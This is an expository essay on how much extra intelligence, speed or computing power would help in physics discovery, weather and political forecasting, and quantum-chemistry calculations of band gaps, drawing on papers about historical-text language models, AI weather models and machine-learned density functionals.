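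A cleverer analyst can avoid wasting data. When measurement errors follow a bell curve, estimating the true value with the median (the middle value) takes 57% more data than using the mean to get the same precision. But for such errors the mean already uses all the information in the measurements about the true value, so nobody can do better from the measurements alone.

Choosing better measurements can achieve much more, and Mercury's orbit is the best example. The planet travels around the Sun in an ellipse, and the ellipse itself slowly turns. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that it turns faster than Newton's law predicts. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. (titotal gives 38, which was Le Verrier's original estimate.) According to general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

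6π*GM* / ( *a*(1 − *e*²)*c*² )

Here *M* is the mass of the Sun, *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century.

The effect was too small for nineteenth-century astronomers to measure over a single orbit, but it accumulated over many. If the ellipse can be located equally well at the beginning and the end, waiting three times as long triples the effect relative to the error. Getting the same improvement by taking more measurements would require nine times as many.

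### Einstein's evidence

Einstein needed little data to develop his two theories of relativity. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, 2026) lists his starting points: the constant speed of light, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and Mercury's orbit. Einstein's formula for Mercury's orbit has no adjustable numbers, so its match with observations was strong evidence as soon as he calculated it in November 1915. More than three years later, during the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers confirmed that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the estimate from Newton's physics.

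*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discovery happens within a narrow set of conjectures that the data support enough to stand out from the noise, but not enough to settle. In 1915, observations of Mercury's orbit made general relativity such a conjecture, whereas three video frames of a falling apple would not favor it over its rivals.

Einstein began thinking about gravity and acceleration in 1907 and finished general relativity eight years later. The work depended little on new experiments, so a system that thought three times as fast might have finished in two years and eight months. This makes general relativity one of the best examples of the value of better or faster thinking.

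Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion, had to come before general relativity. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) examines a rule that favours new theories which fit established ones. Given the physics of 1900, the rule would have strongly disfavoured general relativity. By 1915, when special relativity was established, the rule would have favoured it, partly because general relativity explains why an object's resistance to being pushed is always proportional to its weight. A brilliant thinker in 1900 who trusted the physics of the day could therefore have wrongly rejected general relativity.

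### Whether other physicists would have found it

AISafety.info guesses that ten thousand average physicists would not have discovered relativity, but this is easier to doubt for special relativity than for general relativity. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published most of special relativity's key equations by 1904, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected and named them in 1905. Both still believed in the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, but someone would probably have dropped that idea within a few years.

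David Hilbert came very close to finding the equations of general relativity within a few months of hearing Einstein explain the problem. Einstein lectured in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and Hilbert submitted a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. Surviving printer's proofs suggest that Hilbert added the explicit equations later. Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians alive, so this is poor evidence about what average physicists could do.

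Einstein's ability to find the problem worth solving was probably harder to replace. The physicist Gunnar Nordström also tried to reconcile gravity with special relativity, and by 1913 he had a simpler theory than Einstein's. It predicted that gravity would not bend light and that Mercury's orbit would turn in the wrong direction. Einstein's own 1913 theory predicted 18 arcseconds per century for the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit, instead of the observed 43. Anyone with a new theory could check it against Mercury, so a large number of physicists working independently would have known when one of them succeeded, but very few were trying.

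In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Feynman and others derived Einstein's equations starting from the quantum theory of particles. They already knew the equations, which made the derivation much easier to find. Still, people would probably have discovered general relativity without Einstein, perhaps decades later. Whether many people could replace one Einstein therefore depends on how long a delay is acceptable.

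In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that speed alone would not have been enough. The paper distinguishes induction, which generalises from many cases, deduction, which derives consequences, and abduction, which invents an explanation. In Zahavy's view, Einstein had too little data for induction. Zahavy argues that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text, could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with the assumptions. This is a strong conclusion from a single case. AI systems have since introduced new constructions in mathematics, though people had posed the problems.

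### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it finds general relativity. He suggested this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Nobody has yet reported a model that passes the test.

The closest attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla described to it experiments on phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, a large hint towards general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but mostly it imitated the language of old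 physics books without following the physics.

We can infer little from this failure about what a strong reasoner could do, because models trained only on old text are weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of them on hard multiple-choice science questions from school exams, on which random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-1900 is apparently Hla's model.

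| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text. Almost 98% of it comes from one collection of library books, and papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. Einstein and many of the physicists Einstein read published in German, so a fair version of Hassabis's test would need many more physics texts, in more than one language.

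A success would be hard to trust because later knowledge can leak into old text through library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. Modern models can also introduce later knowledge when researchers use them to train an old-text model to answer questions. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues allowed only example answers whose words, apart from a short list of common ones, came from a passage written before 1913.

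Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that their model, talkie, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and a 1935 law, even though they had tried to exclude everything after 1930 from its training data. Talkie can't take the relativity test anyway, since general relativity was 15 years old by its cut-off. The team tested whether it could learn computer programming, which was also new to it, from a few examples. It solved only very simple problems. In one, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them.

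Testing models on invented worlds avoids the problem of leaked answers, because the laws of those worlds appear in no book. Dong Zhang described such worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to infer the laws, state them precisely and predict new events. Six of 15 runs passed in a world where force equals mass times velocity, and six of 15 passed in one that follows Aristotle's physics. None passed in a more complicated world. There, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to real physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed their errors at least two-thirds of the time. Laboratories have released stronger models since, so these scores may be out of date.

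More data doesn't guarantee that a system will find a law either. Zhang Jiaxin describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but its predictions implied a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers what it would mean if AI systems passed such tests but still found no new fundamental theory of the real world. The remaining laws might be too complicated, or beyond the reach of experiments. The second possibility is serious for a theory that unites gravity with quantum physics. Physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become strong at about 10^15 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. An accelerator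 that reached this energy with magnets of the same strength would be more than 2,000 light-years around. A more intelligent system would have to find an indirect test, some small effect that accumulates like the shift in Mercury's orbit, and there may not be one.

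## Forecasting the weather and human affairs

Weather forecasters already have the laws of moving air, which physicists wrote down in the nineteenth century. They also need to know what the air is doing now, and any error about that grows over time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that errors grow this way even in three simple equations for a fluid heated from below. Nothing in the equations is random, yet two starting states that differ by "imperceptible amounts" can develop into very different ones. Such systems are called chaotic, and the atmosphere appears to be one.

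### What three times the precision adds

Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*, and the error doubles every *T* days. After *t* days it has grown to

*e* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size *E*, it lasts

*t* = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

Measuring the starting conditions three times as precisely replaces *e* with *e*/3, which lengthens the forecast by *T* × log₂ 3, or about 1.58 × *T*. If the doubling time *T* is two days, the forecast gains about 3.2 days, whether it originally lasted five days or fifteen. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) gives a doubling time of two to four days, so the gain could be as much as 6.3 days.

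Each further tripling of the starting state's precision adds the same few days to the forecast. If errors double every two days, extending a 10-day forecast to 30 days would require a starting state 1,024 times as precise. A clever analyst can estimate the starting state somewhat better from the same readings, but most of that precision would have to come from more and better instruments.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

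In 1969 Lorenz went further and concluded that, past a certain point, reducing the starting error would not extend a forecast's range unless the error could be removed completely. Errors in a weather system a thousand kilometres across take days to double, but errors in its clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside those clouds faster still. The small errors then spread to the larger scales. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict motions the size of a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

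Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the idea with a series. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Imagine that observations are perfect and that such a model forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller motions. If errors in these double twice as fast, the improvement adds only half as much time as the original forecast lasted. The next halving adds a quarter as much, and so on:

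7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

In Palmer's illustrative series, even infinitely small boxes would only double the forecast's range. Lorenz reckoned that a model with boxes twice as wide might run ten times as fast. On that basis, three times the computing power would allow boxes about 1.4 times narrower, which in Palmer's series would extend the forecast from seven days to about nine.

Nobody has proved that the horizon exists. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer et al., 2014) described whether the Navier–Stokes equations imply one as an open question, although simulations and real forecasts suggest that the atmosphere behaves as if they do. OpenAI's proof that a smooth flow can break down answers a related question but does not show that ordinary weather has a horizon.

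Lorenz's result also depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If energy falls steeply enough as motions get smaller, the limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast disappears. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to his model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that falls off slowly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) question how much small-scale errors matter in practice. In simulations of two winter storms, the largest starting errors were at the largest scales, so tiny relative errors in the big patterns may often spoil a forecast before small-scale errors could. In that case, measuring the big patterns better would still improve forecasts.

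### Thirty days, with hindsight

Estimates of how far ahead the weather can be predicted vary widely. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites simulations that put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports a study from Miami that puts the maximum at around 129 days.

Vonich and Hakim tried to get past the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on decades of weather records. They started it at 732 moments in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of cases tuned over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

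Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the outcome. Vonich and Hakim offered them as proof that good enough starting states exist. They argued that if small errors wiped out all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should work for a month.

The adjustments may also have hidden GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on that day. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they also tried leaving the starting state alone and tuning a small part of GraphCast instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from tuning the starting state. Tuning the model separately for each day reduced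 it by 87%. Because tuning gives so much freedom to fit a known outcome, they now doubt their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

Some of the correction seems real. When Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, Pangu-Weather's error fell by an average of 21%, compared with 14% without that rule. But both models learned from the same records, so they could share errors.

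AI models are also doubtful evidence about the horizon because they lack the fast growth of small errors that is thought to cause it. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the starting differences between pairs of forecasts a thousandfold. The differences grew very quickly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four newer AI models also reproduce this early growth poorly.

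*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow error growth in AI weather models to training data that leave out small and fast motions, and argues that this omission improves the forecasts. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without having to track the small motions, whose errors would grow quickly. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that steps forward one hour at a time gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, and its error growth was much closer to the fast growth in physics-based models.

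The comparison is imperfect because the one-hour version has to feed its output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trend in a small artificial system, where they could also add or remove the small-scale variables.

### An extra day of hurricane warning

Hurricane forecasts turned out to be well short of the ultimate limit, whatever it is. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone model predicts storms' paths, strength and wind extent three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. The test covered storms from 2023 and 2024. At the pace of the past 20 years, this improvement would have taken about a decade.

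If forecast errors double every two days, a starting state 1.4 times as precise would give forecasters one extra day. Google DeepMind gained that extra day without new instruments. It trained its model on almost 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model uses grid boxes 28 kilometres wide, much larger than those in the models specialists use to forecast a storm's strength. The company says nobody fully understands why such coarse data are enough. The explanation Hassanzadeh and colleagues give for AI weather models in general could also apply here.

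If meteorologists had kept improving forecasts at their previous pace, they would probably have reached the same accuracy in the 2030s. Many people could therefore make the same improvement given ten years, but that would be too late for anyone in the path of this year's storms. More meteorologists might have done it sooner, though weather agencies had already been working on the problem for decades.

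No crowd could do the model's work by hand. If each number in the data takes four bytes, 20 terabytes hold about five trillion numbers. Ten thousand people who each read one number a second, without sleeping, would need 16 years to read them all. Each would then know only a ten-thousandth of the data, and they would still have to find the patterns that run through all of it. But a fairly small group of people, with help from forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center and elsewhere, built a tool to do what they could not do unaided, as people also did with AlphaFold.

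### Smith's cloud laws

Fortune (2025) describes the hurricane model as finding patterns in past storms that might elude human forecasters. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, calls such patterns "cloud laws", meaning regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. His main example is language. Linguists and programmers spent decades looking for rules that would let a computer converse, with little success. Language models then learned to converse from examples, and nobody can write down how they do it. Smith suggests that economies, politics, plasmas and turbulent air may also follow cloud laws.

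If they do, adding people would not help much. People on a team share knowledge through words or equations, and a cloud law cannot be expressed in either. Smith takes this as an argument against Chollet's view that groups of people with ordinary tools can match what machines discover.

Weather is a better test of the idea than language, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. The results partly support Smith. People have long written formulas for the average effect of clouds and eddies that are too small for their models to represent, so at least a rough version of the law fits on paper. AI models seem to have learned a more accurate version that nobody has yet written down, though it may still be possible to do so.

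A person three times as intelligent would not find cloud laws much easier to grasp, because even a tripled working memory would hold only a handful of causes, while the small version of GraphCast has 36.7 million adjustable numbers. Smith similarly argues that discovering such laws would depend on a computer's ability to handle huge amounts of data, not on how its intelligence compares with a person's.

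Patterns learned from past storms are least reliable for unprecedented storms. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* quotes a researcher who calls the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

### Elections, wars and markets

Some forecasts fail because the available facts do not settle the outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the error that remains irreducible. In a passage that Smith quotes, they argue that there are few real-world tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess, and that in many others trained people are already close to the irreducible error. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

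The usual measure of such forecasts, the Brier score, shows what they mean. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. If the available facts justify a probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

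*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. If the facts justify 70%, a perfect reasoner scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22.

In a close election, the first part is large. Suppose a candidate leads by one point in the final polls, and the polls typically miss the lead by three points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has a 63% chance of winning, so anyone can be right 63% of the time by picking the favourite. A system with three times the odds of being right would be right 84% of the time, but it could not reach that figure by thinking harder about the same polls. If the polls had a typical error of one point and still showed a one-point lead, anyone who picked the favourite would be right 84% of the time.

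Wars can depend on decisions that a few leaders have not yet made or have kept secret. Heylighen (2026) makes the same point about crime in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Statistics can show where crime is likely, but nobody has data on the moods and chance encounters that lead a particular person to commit a particular crime. Markets are also hard to predict because traders react to forecasts. If a system works out that a share will rise tomorrow and buys it today, the purchase pushes up the price and leaves less profit to make.

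None of this shows that people are close to the limit. Tetlock's superforecasters did far better than the other volunteers, so most people were leaving a lot of information unused. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their claim concerns trained people and teams. But past estimates of what is predictable have been badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention a calculation that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data, but AI models do it with about 40. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search for a nearly identical day in the past, which is not how neural networks learn.

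Political forecasters have much less data to learn from than weather forecasters. Weather records cover the whole planet every few hours, whereas a large country holds a national election every few years, often with new candidates and issues. A method that needs thousands of similar cases may have too little data to forecast elections.

### AI against human forecasters

ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events, allows a direct comparison. The questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scores from 2024.

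| Forecaster | Brier score, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best language model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best language model, without it | 0.136 |

Superforecasters' error was about a fifth lower than the public's, so at least that much of the public's error was avoidable. The table can't show how much of the remaining 0.096 was also avoidable. The 2024 result fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the best model was no better than the public even when it could see the crowd's answers. But those models are far weaker than today's, which solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so the 2024 scores are weak evidence of whether the prediction still holds.

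Raw scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only one question in ten ends in "yes", a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions can answer 10% every time and score 0.09, which is better than the superforecasters in the table. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with base-rate forecasts like this one, and with one another, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. This comparison can show whether a model adds information to the base rate, but not whether it beats a team of people.

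Small tests can't settle the matter either. If two forecasters' scores on the same question typically differ by about 0.1 in either direction, it takes about 400 questions to establish an average difference of 0.01. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists an earlier study in which a group of 12 language models did about as well as a human crowd on 31 questions. On the same assumption, that study could have detected only an average difference of 0.036 or more, which is larger than the gap between superforecasters and the public.

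Few countries hold 400 national elections in a century, so a small advantage at forecasting one country's elections could remain unproven for generations. Such an advantage might still be valuable. *Foresight Arena* estimates that even a good forecaster can improve on the prices of a busy prediction market by only 0.01 to 0.03. Someone who did that reliably on thousands of questions could make a lot of money.

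### Steering needs only short forecasts

Someone who can act on a system repeatedly can keep it on course without knowing where it will be in a month. Suppose an error doubles every two days. Over 30 days without correction, it grows 32,768-fold. If someone measures the system every day and corrects the deviation to within the measurement error, the deviation never exceeds about 1.4 times that error.

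You can balance a broom on your palm without predicting which way it will fall ten seconds from now, because you can see which way it is leaning and move your hand. For a stick 90 centimetres long, a small lean doubles in about 0.17 seconds, and people take roughly 0.2 seconds to react, so they can just about keep up. For a 10-centimetre pencil, the lean doubles in less than 0.06 seconds and grows elevenfold before the hand moves.

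A system that reacted three times as fast as a person would find balancing a pencil as easy as a person finds balancing a broom. No number of people could match this advantage, because each of them would react too late. The whole system would have to be faster, including its senses and muscles. Balancing a pencil takes very little intelligence, though, since a simple machine with quick sensors can do it.

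Heylighen argues that an AI could never remove every obstacle to its plans, because the list of things that might go wrong, such as rust or rodents, is endless. This is a good objection to a plan made entirely in advance, but a much weaker one to a system that notices problems as they arise. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described achieving a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits. Heylighen adds that living things evolved to cope with dangers that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. An AI could cope in the same way by correcting its course as it went.

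The same applies to human affairs. A political campaign can try a message, see how voters respond and change it, without having to predict the election a year ahead. A more persuasive system would gain more from each attempt.

Diverting an approaching hurricane would also require moving an enormous amount of air or heat, even for someone who knew how to do it. A tiny push weeks earlier might have the same effect, but choosing the right push would require a long-range forecast, which chaos makes very difficult.

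Delays can make repeated correction useless even when each correction is strong enough. When a central bank changes interest rates, the full effect on prices can take a year or more to appear. If the bank reacts to every monthly figure in the meantime, it may correct the same problem several times and cause a new one. A system that thinks three times as fast would have to wait just as long to see whether its last correction worked.

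## Predicting how molecules and materials behave

Chemists and materials scientists can often write down the equation that governs a small molecule or a pure crystal, along with everything that goes into it, and still be unable to solve it. The equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, describes how electrons behave. Weather forecasts, by contrast, fail mainly because nobody can measure the air precisely enough.

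titotal, who argued that webcam frames can't reveal general relativity, works in this field. An AI with internet access doesn't need to discover the laws of everyday physics, titotal points out, because it can look them up. But it still has to calculate what they imply, and its computing time is limited. titotal concludes that even a superintelligence would have to do experiments to learn things that follow, in principle, from laws it already knows.

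### The band gap

titotal's example is a property of solids. In a semiconductor or an insulator there is a range of energies that no electron can have, and the width of that range is the band gap. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any material to within 1%, given only its composition and crystal structure.

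The difficulty is that every electron repels every other, so a physicist can't treat them one at a time. The solution of Schrödinger's equation, the wavefunction, has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Suppose we divide space into 10 points in each direction, which makes 1,000 places. One electron then needs a table of 1,000 numbers, two electrons need a million, and *N* electrons need

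1,000^*N* = 10^(3*N*)

The repeating unit of salt is one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, which together have 28 electrons. The table for these electrons would have 10^84 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80. Many entries are redundant because electrons are identical, but more than 10^54 would remain.

Physicists therefore approximate. The most common method, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each place. Describing the density on the same grid takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is enough, in principle, to determine the energy. But nobody knows the exact form of one term in the calculation, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the complicated ways electrons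 avoid one another.

titotal compares two approximations. The local density approximation (LDA) treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform sea of electrons. It is fast, but Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, put its band gaps about 50% too low. The other approximation, GW, calculates how the rest of the electrons respond when one joins or leaves. It is much more accurate, but its cost grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, while the cost of LDA grows as the cube. If a supercomputer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, titotal's rough comparison gives these times:

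| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In the 2006 results titotal cites, even the best version of GW missed the band gap of diamond by 8% and that of zinc oxide by 11%. titotal therefore concludes that current methods can't guarantee accuracy to within 1% in any practical amount of computing time.

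### Three times the computing power

If the cost of a calculation grows as *N*^*k*, three times the computing power allows a system 3^(1/*k*) times as large in the same time:

cost grows as the cube: 3^(1/3) ≈ 1.44

cost grows as the fourth power: 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32

LDA takes 17 hours for 1,000 electrons, and a computer three times as powerful could handle 1,442 in the same time. GW takes two years for 1,000 electrons, and the more powerful computer could handle 1,316 in that time. If the computing time doubles with each extra particle, as it does with each step of a blind search, tripling the computing power adds only about 1.6 particles, whether there were ten to begin with or a thousand. In titotal's grid, each electron makes the table 1,000 times larger, so tripling the memory would add less than a sixth of an electron.

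Anyone can also match this advantage by renting three times as many computers or waiting three times as long, so the system gains very little from threefold resources here if it uses them to run the same methods.

A better method can speed up a calculation far more than tripling the computing power can. A method as accurate as GW and as fast as LDA would cut titotal's two-year calculation to 17 hours. Matching that thousandfold speedup with the old method would take more than six successive triplings of computing power.

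### Learning the missing term

When titotal wrote about band gaps in 2023, machine learning mostly made DFT faster without making it more accurate. A better approximation to the exchange-correlation functional has since changed this, as titotal said it might.

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, describe Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that supplies the missing term. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from slower, more accurate calculations. Its average error on a standard set of 55 kinds of chemical problem is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), compared with 3.2 for the best conventional functional they tested. That functional is a hybrid, a class whose computing time grows as the fourth power of the system's size or faster, while Skala's grows as the cube. Skala is as fast as a popular simpler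 functional on graphics processors, according to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*.

Chemists want errors below about 1 kcal/mol, because small errors in energy become large errors in speed. A reaction has to get over an energy barrier, and an error Δ*E* in the height of the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of

exp( Δ*E* / *RT* )

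where *RT* is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. On one set of barriers, Skala's average error is 1.75 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a factor of 19. The best conventional functional of similar cost is off by 4.15 kcal/mol, or a factor of 1,100. Skala is a huge improvement, but it still can't reliably tell a reaction that takes an hour from one that takes most of a day.

Part of the improvement came from an idea about how to design the network, not from data. When Luise and colleagues removed the component that connects different points in space and trained the rest on the same data, the average error roughly doubled.

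Skala learned only from atoms and molecules, so solids are a hard test for it. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports band gaps calculated with Skala for 15 solids. The average error was 0.43 electronvolts (eV), compared with 1.41 for LDA and 0.44 for HSE, a widely used hybrid. But Skala underestimated the size of all ten crystals in another test, so it probably binds the atoms of a solid too tightly.

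A second approach keeps the fast functional and trains a network to predict its error. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) does this for PBE, a fast functional slightly more advanced than LDA, and for HSE, and compares the results with GW on 132 materials.

| Method | Approximate cost (PBE = 1) | Average error in band gap |
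|---|---|---|
| PBE | 1 | 1.13 eV |
| PBE with learned correction | 1 | 0.41 eV |
| HSE | 100 to 1,000 | 0.46 eV |
| HSE with learned correction | 100 to 1,000 | 0.35 eV |
| GW | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.28 eV |

The corrected PBE figure slightly understates the error because the network was trained on some of these materials. On the others, the error was 0.48 eV.

Teams of people developed these methods with ordinary machine learning tools, so this kind of progress has so far been possible for many people working together, without a more intelligent system. Such a system might still have found the methods years earlier if it had better ideas.

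### How far this answers titotal

Machine learning has greatly reduced the computation these calculations need, but it has not brought their error close to titotal's 1%. Half of the materials that Carvalho and colleagues collected have a measured band gap below 2.2 eV. One percent of a 2.2 eV gap is 0.022 eV, and the average error of GW is about 13 times as large.

The measurements are not that accurate either. Where Carvalho and colleagues found several published values for the same material, the standard deviation was typically 0.10 eV, almost five times titotal's margin. A system that predicted such a band gap to within 1% could not prove it without a better experiment. titotal also points out that real samples contain impurities that the ideal crystal in a calculation doesn't have.

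But a good enough calculation can expose a bad measurement. For beryllium selenide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a band gap of 3.98 eV with their most advanced version of GW, far below the 5.5 eV in their reference data. A later experiment had found 3.8 eV, and the experiment that gave 5.5 eV had probably measured the energy of a different transition.

Their result for diamond is less reassuring because it is accurate only where two errors happen to cancel. The calculated gap is 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but the calculation leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error offsets that omission. Even an exact solution for the electrons that held the atoms still would give a gap about 7% too high.

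Most practical work doesn't need 1% accuracy. To find a new material, researchers can discard most candidates with a rough calculation, narrow down the rest with a slower one, and test the few that remain in a laboratory. Carvalho and colleagues looked at 73 materials with measured gaps between 1.0 and 1.5 eV, the best range for a simple solar cell. Their corrected PBE calculations put 31 of them in that range. A search that relied on those calculations alone would have missed the other 42. To include more of them, it would have to accept a wider range of calculated gaps and test more materials.

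For catalysts, a functional's errors can be qualitative as well as numerical. Standard functionals predict that carbon monoxide settles in the hollows between the atoms of a platinum surface, but experiments find it on top of single atoms. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, trained a functional that predicts the correct position. It did so even when they excluded all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training, so it had learned something from other metals that carries over to platinum.

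Networks that predict energy directly from the positions of atoms, without solving the equations, can fail badly outside their training data. Lee and Dieng (2025) tested such models in *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* The largest had been trained on more than 100 million structures. Some still gave the wrong shape for the energy of simple two-atom molecules as the atoms moved apart, and they could not reproduce the repulsion between two bare protons, which follows a formula taught in school physics. Skala avoids this mistake because DFT calculates that repulsion exactly and leaves only one term for the network to learn.

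### Wavefunctions without the table

titotal's table of 10^84 numbers is not the only way to represent a wavefunction. A neural network can compute the value for any arrangement of electrons when it is needed, much as a formula can replace a table of square roots. Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, used this method for molecules of up to 12 atoms and got energies to within about 0.24 kcal/mol. One of the molecules was benzene, which has 42 electrons and would need 10^126 numbers on titotal's grid.

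To keep the neural network's error below 1 kcal/mol, computing time had to grow roughly as the number of electrons to the power of 5.2. For the standard high-accuracy method in chemistry, the power is 7. Three times the computing power therefore allows a molecule with 1.24 times as many electrons using the neural network, compared with 1.17 times using the standard method. For benzene, a network with three times as many adjustable numbers had an error about 1.8 times smaller.

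Larger networks had brought little benefit until Jiang and colleagues found a better way to train them. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, concludes that scale reliably improves accuracy, but only after that advance in training. It also describes networks that apply what they learned from one system to another, which in one case reduced the computation needed to train for a large piece of a crystal by a factor of fifty.

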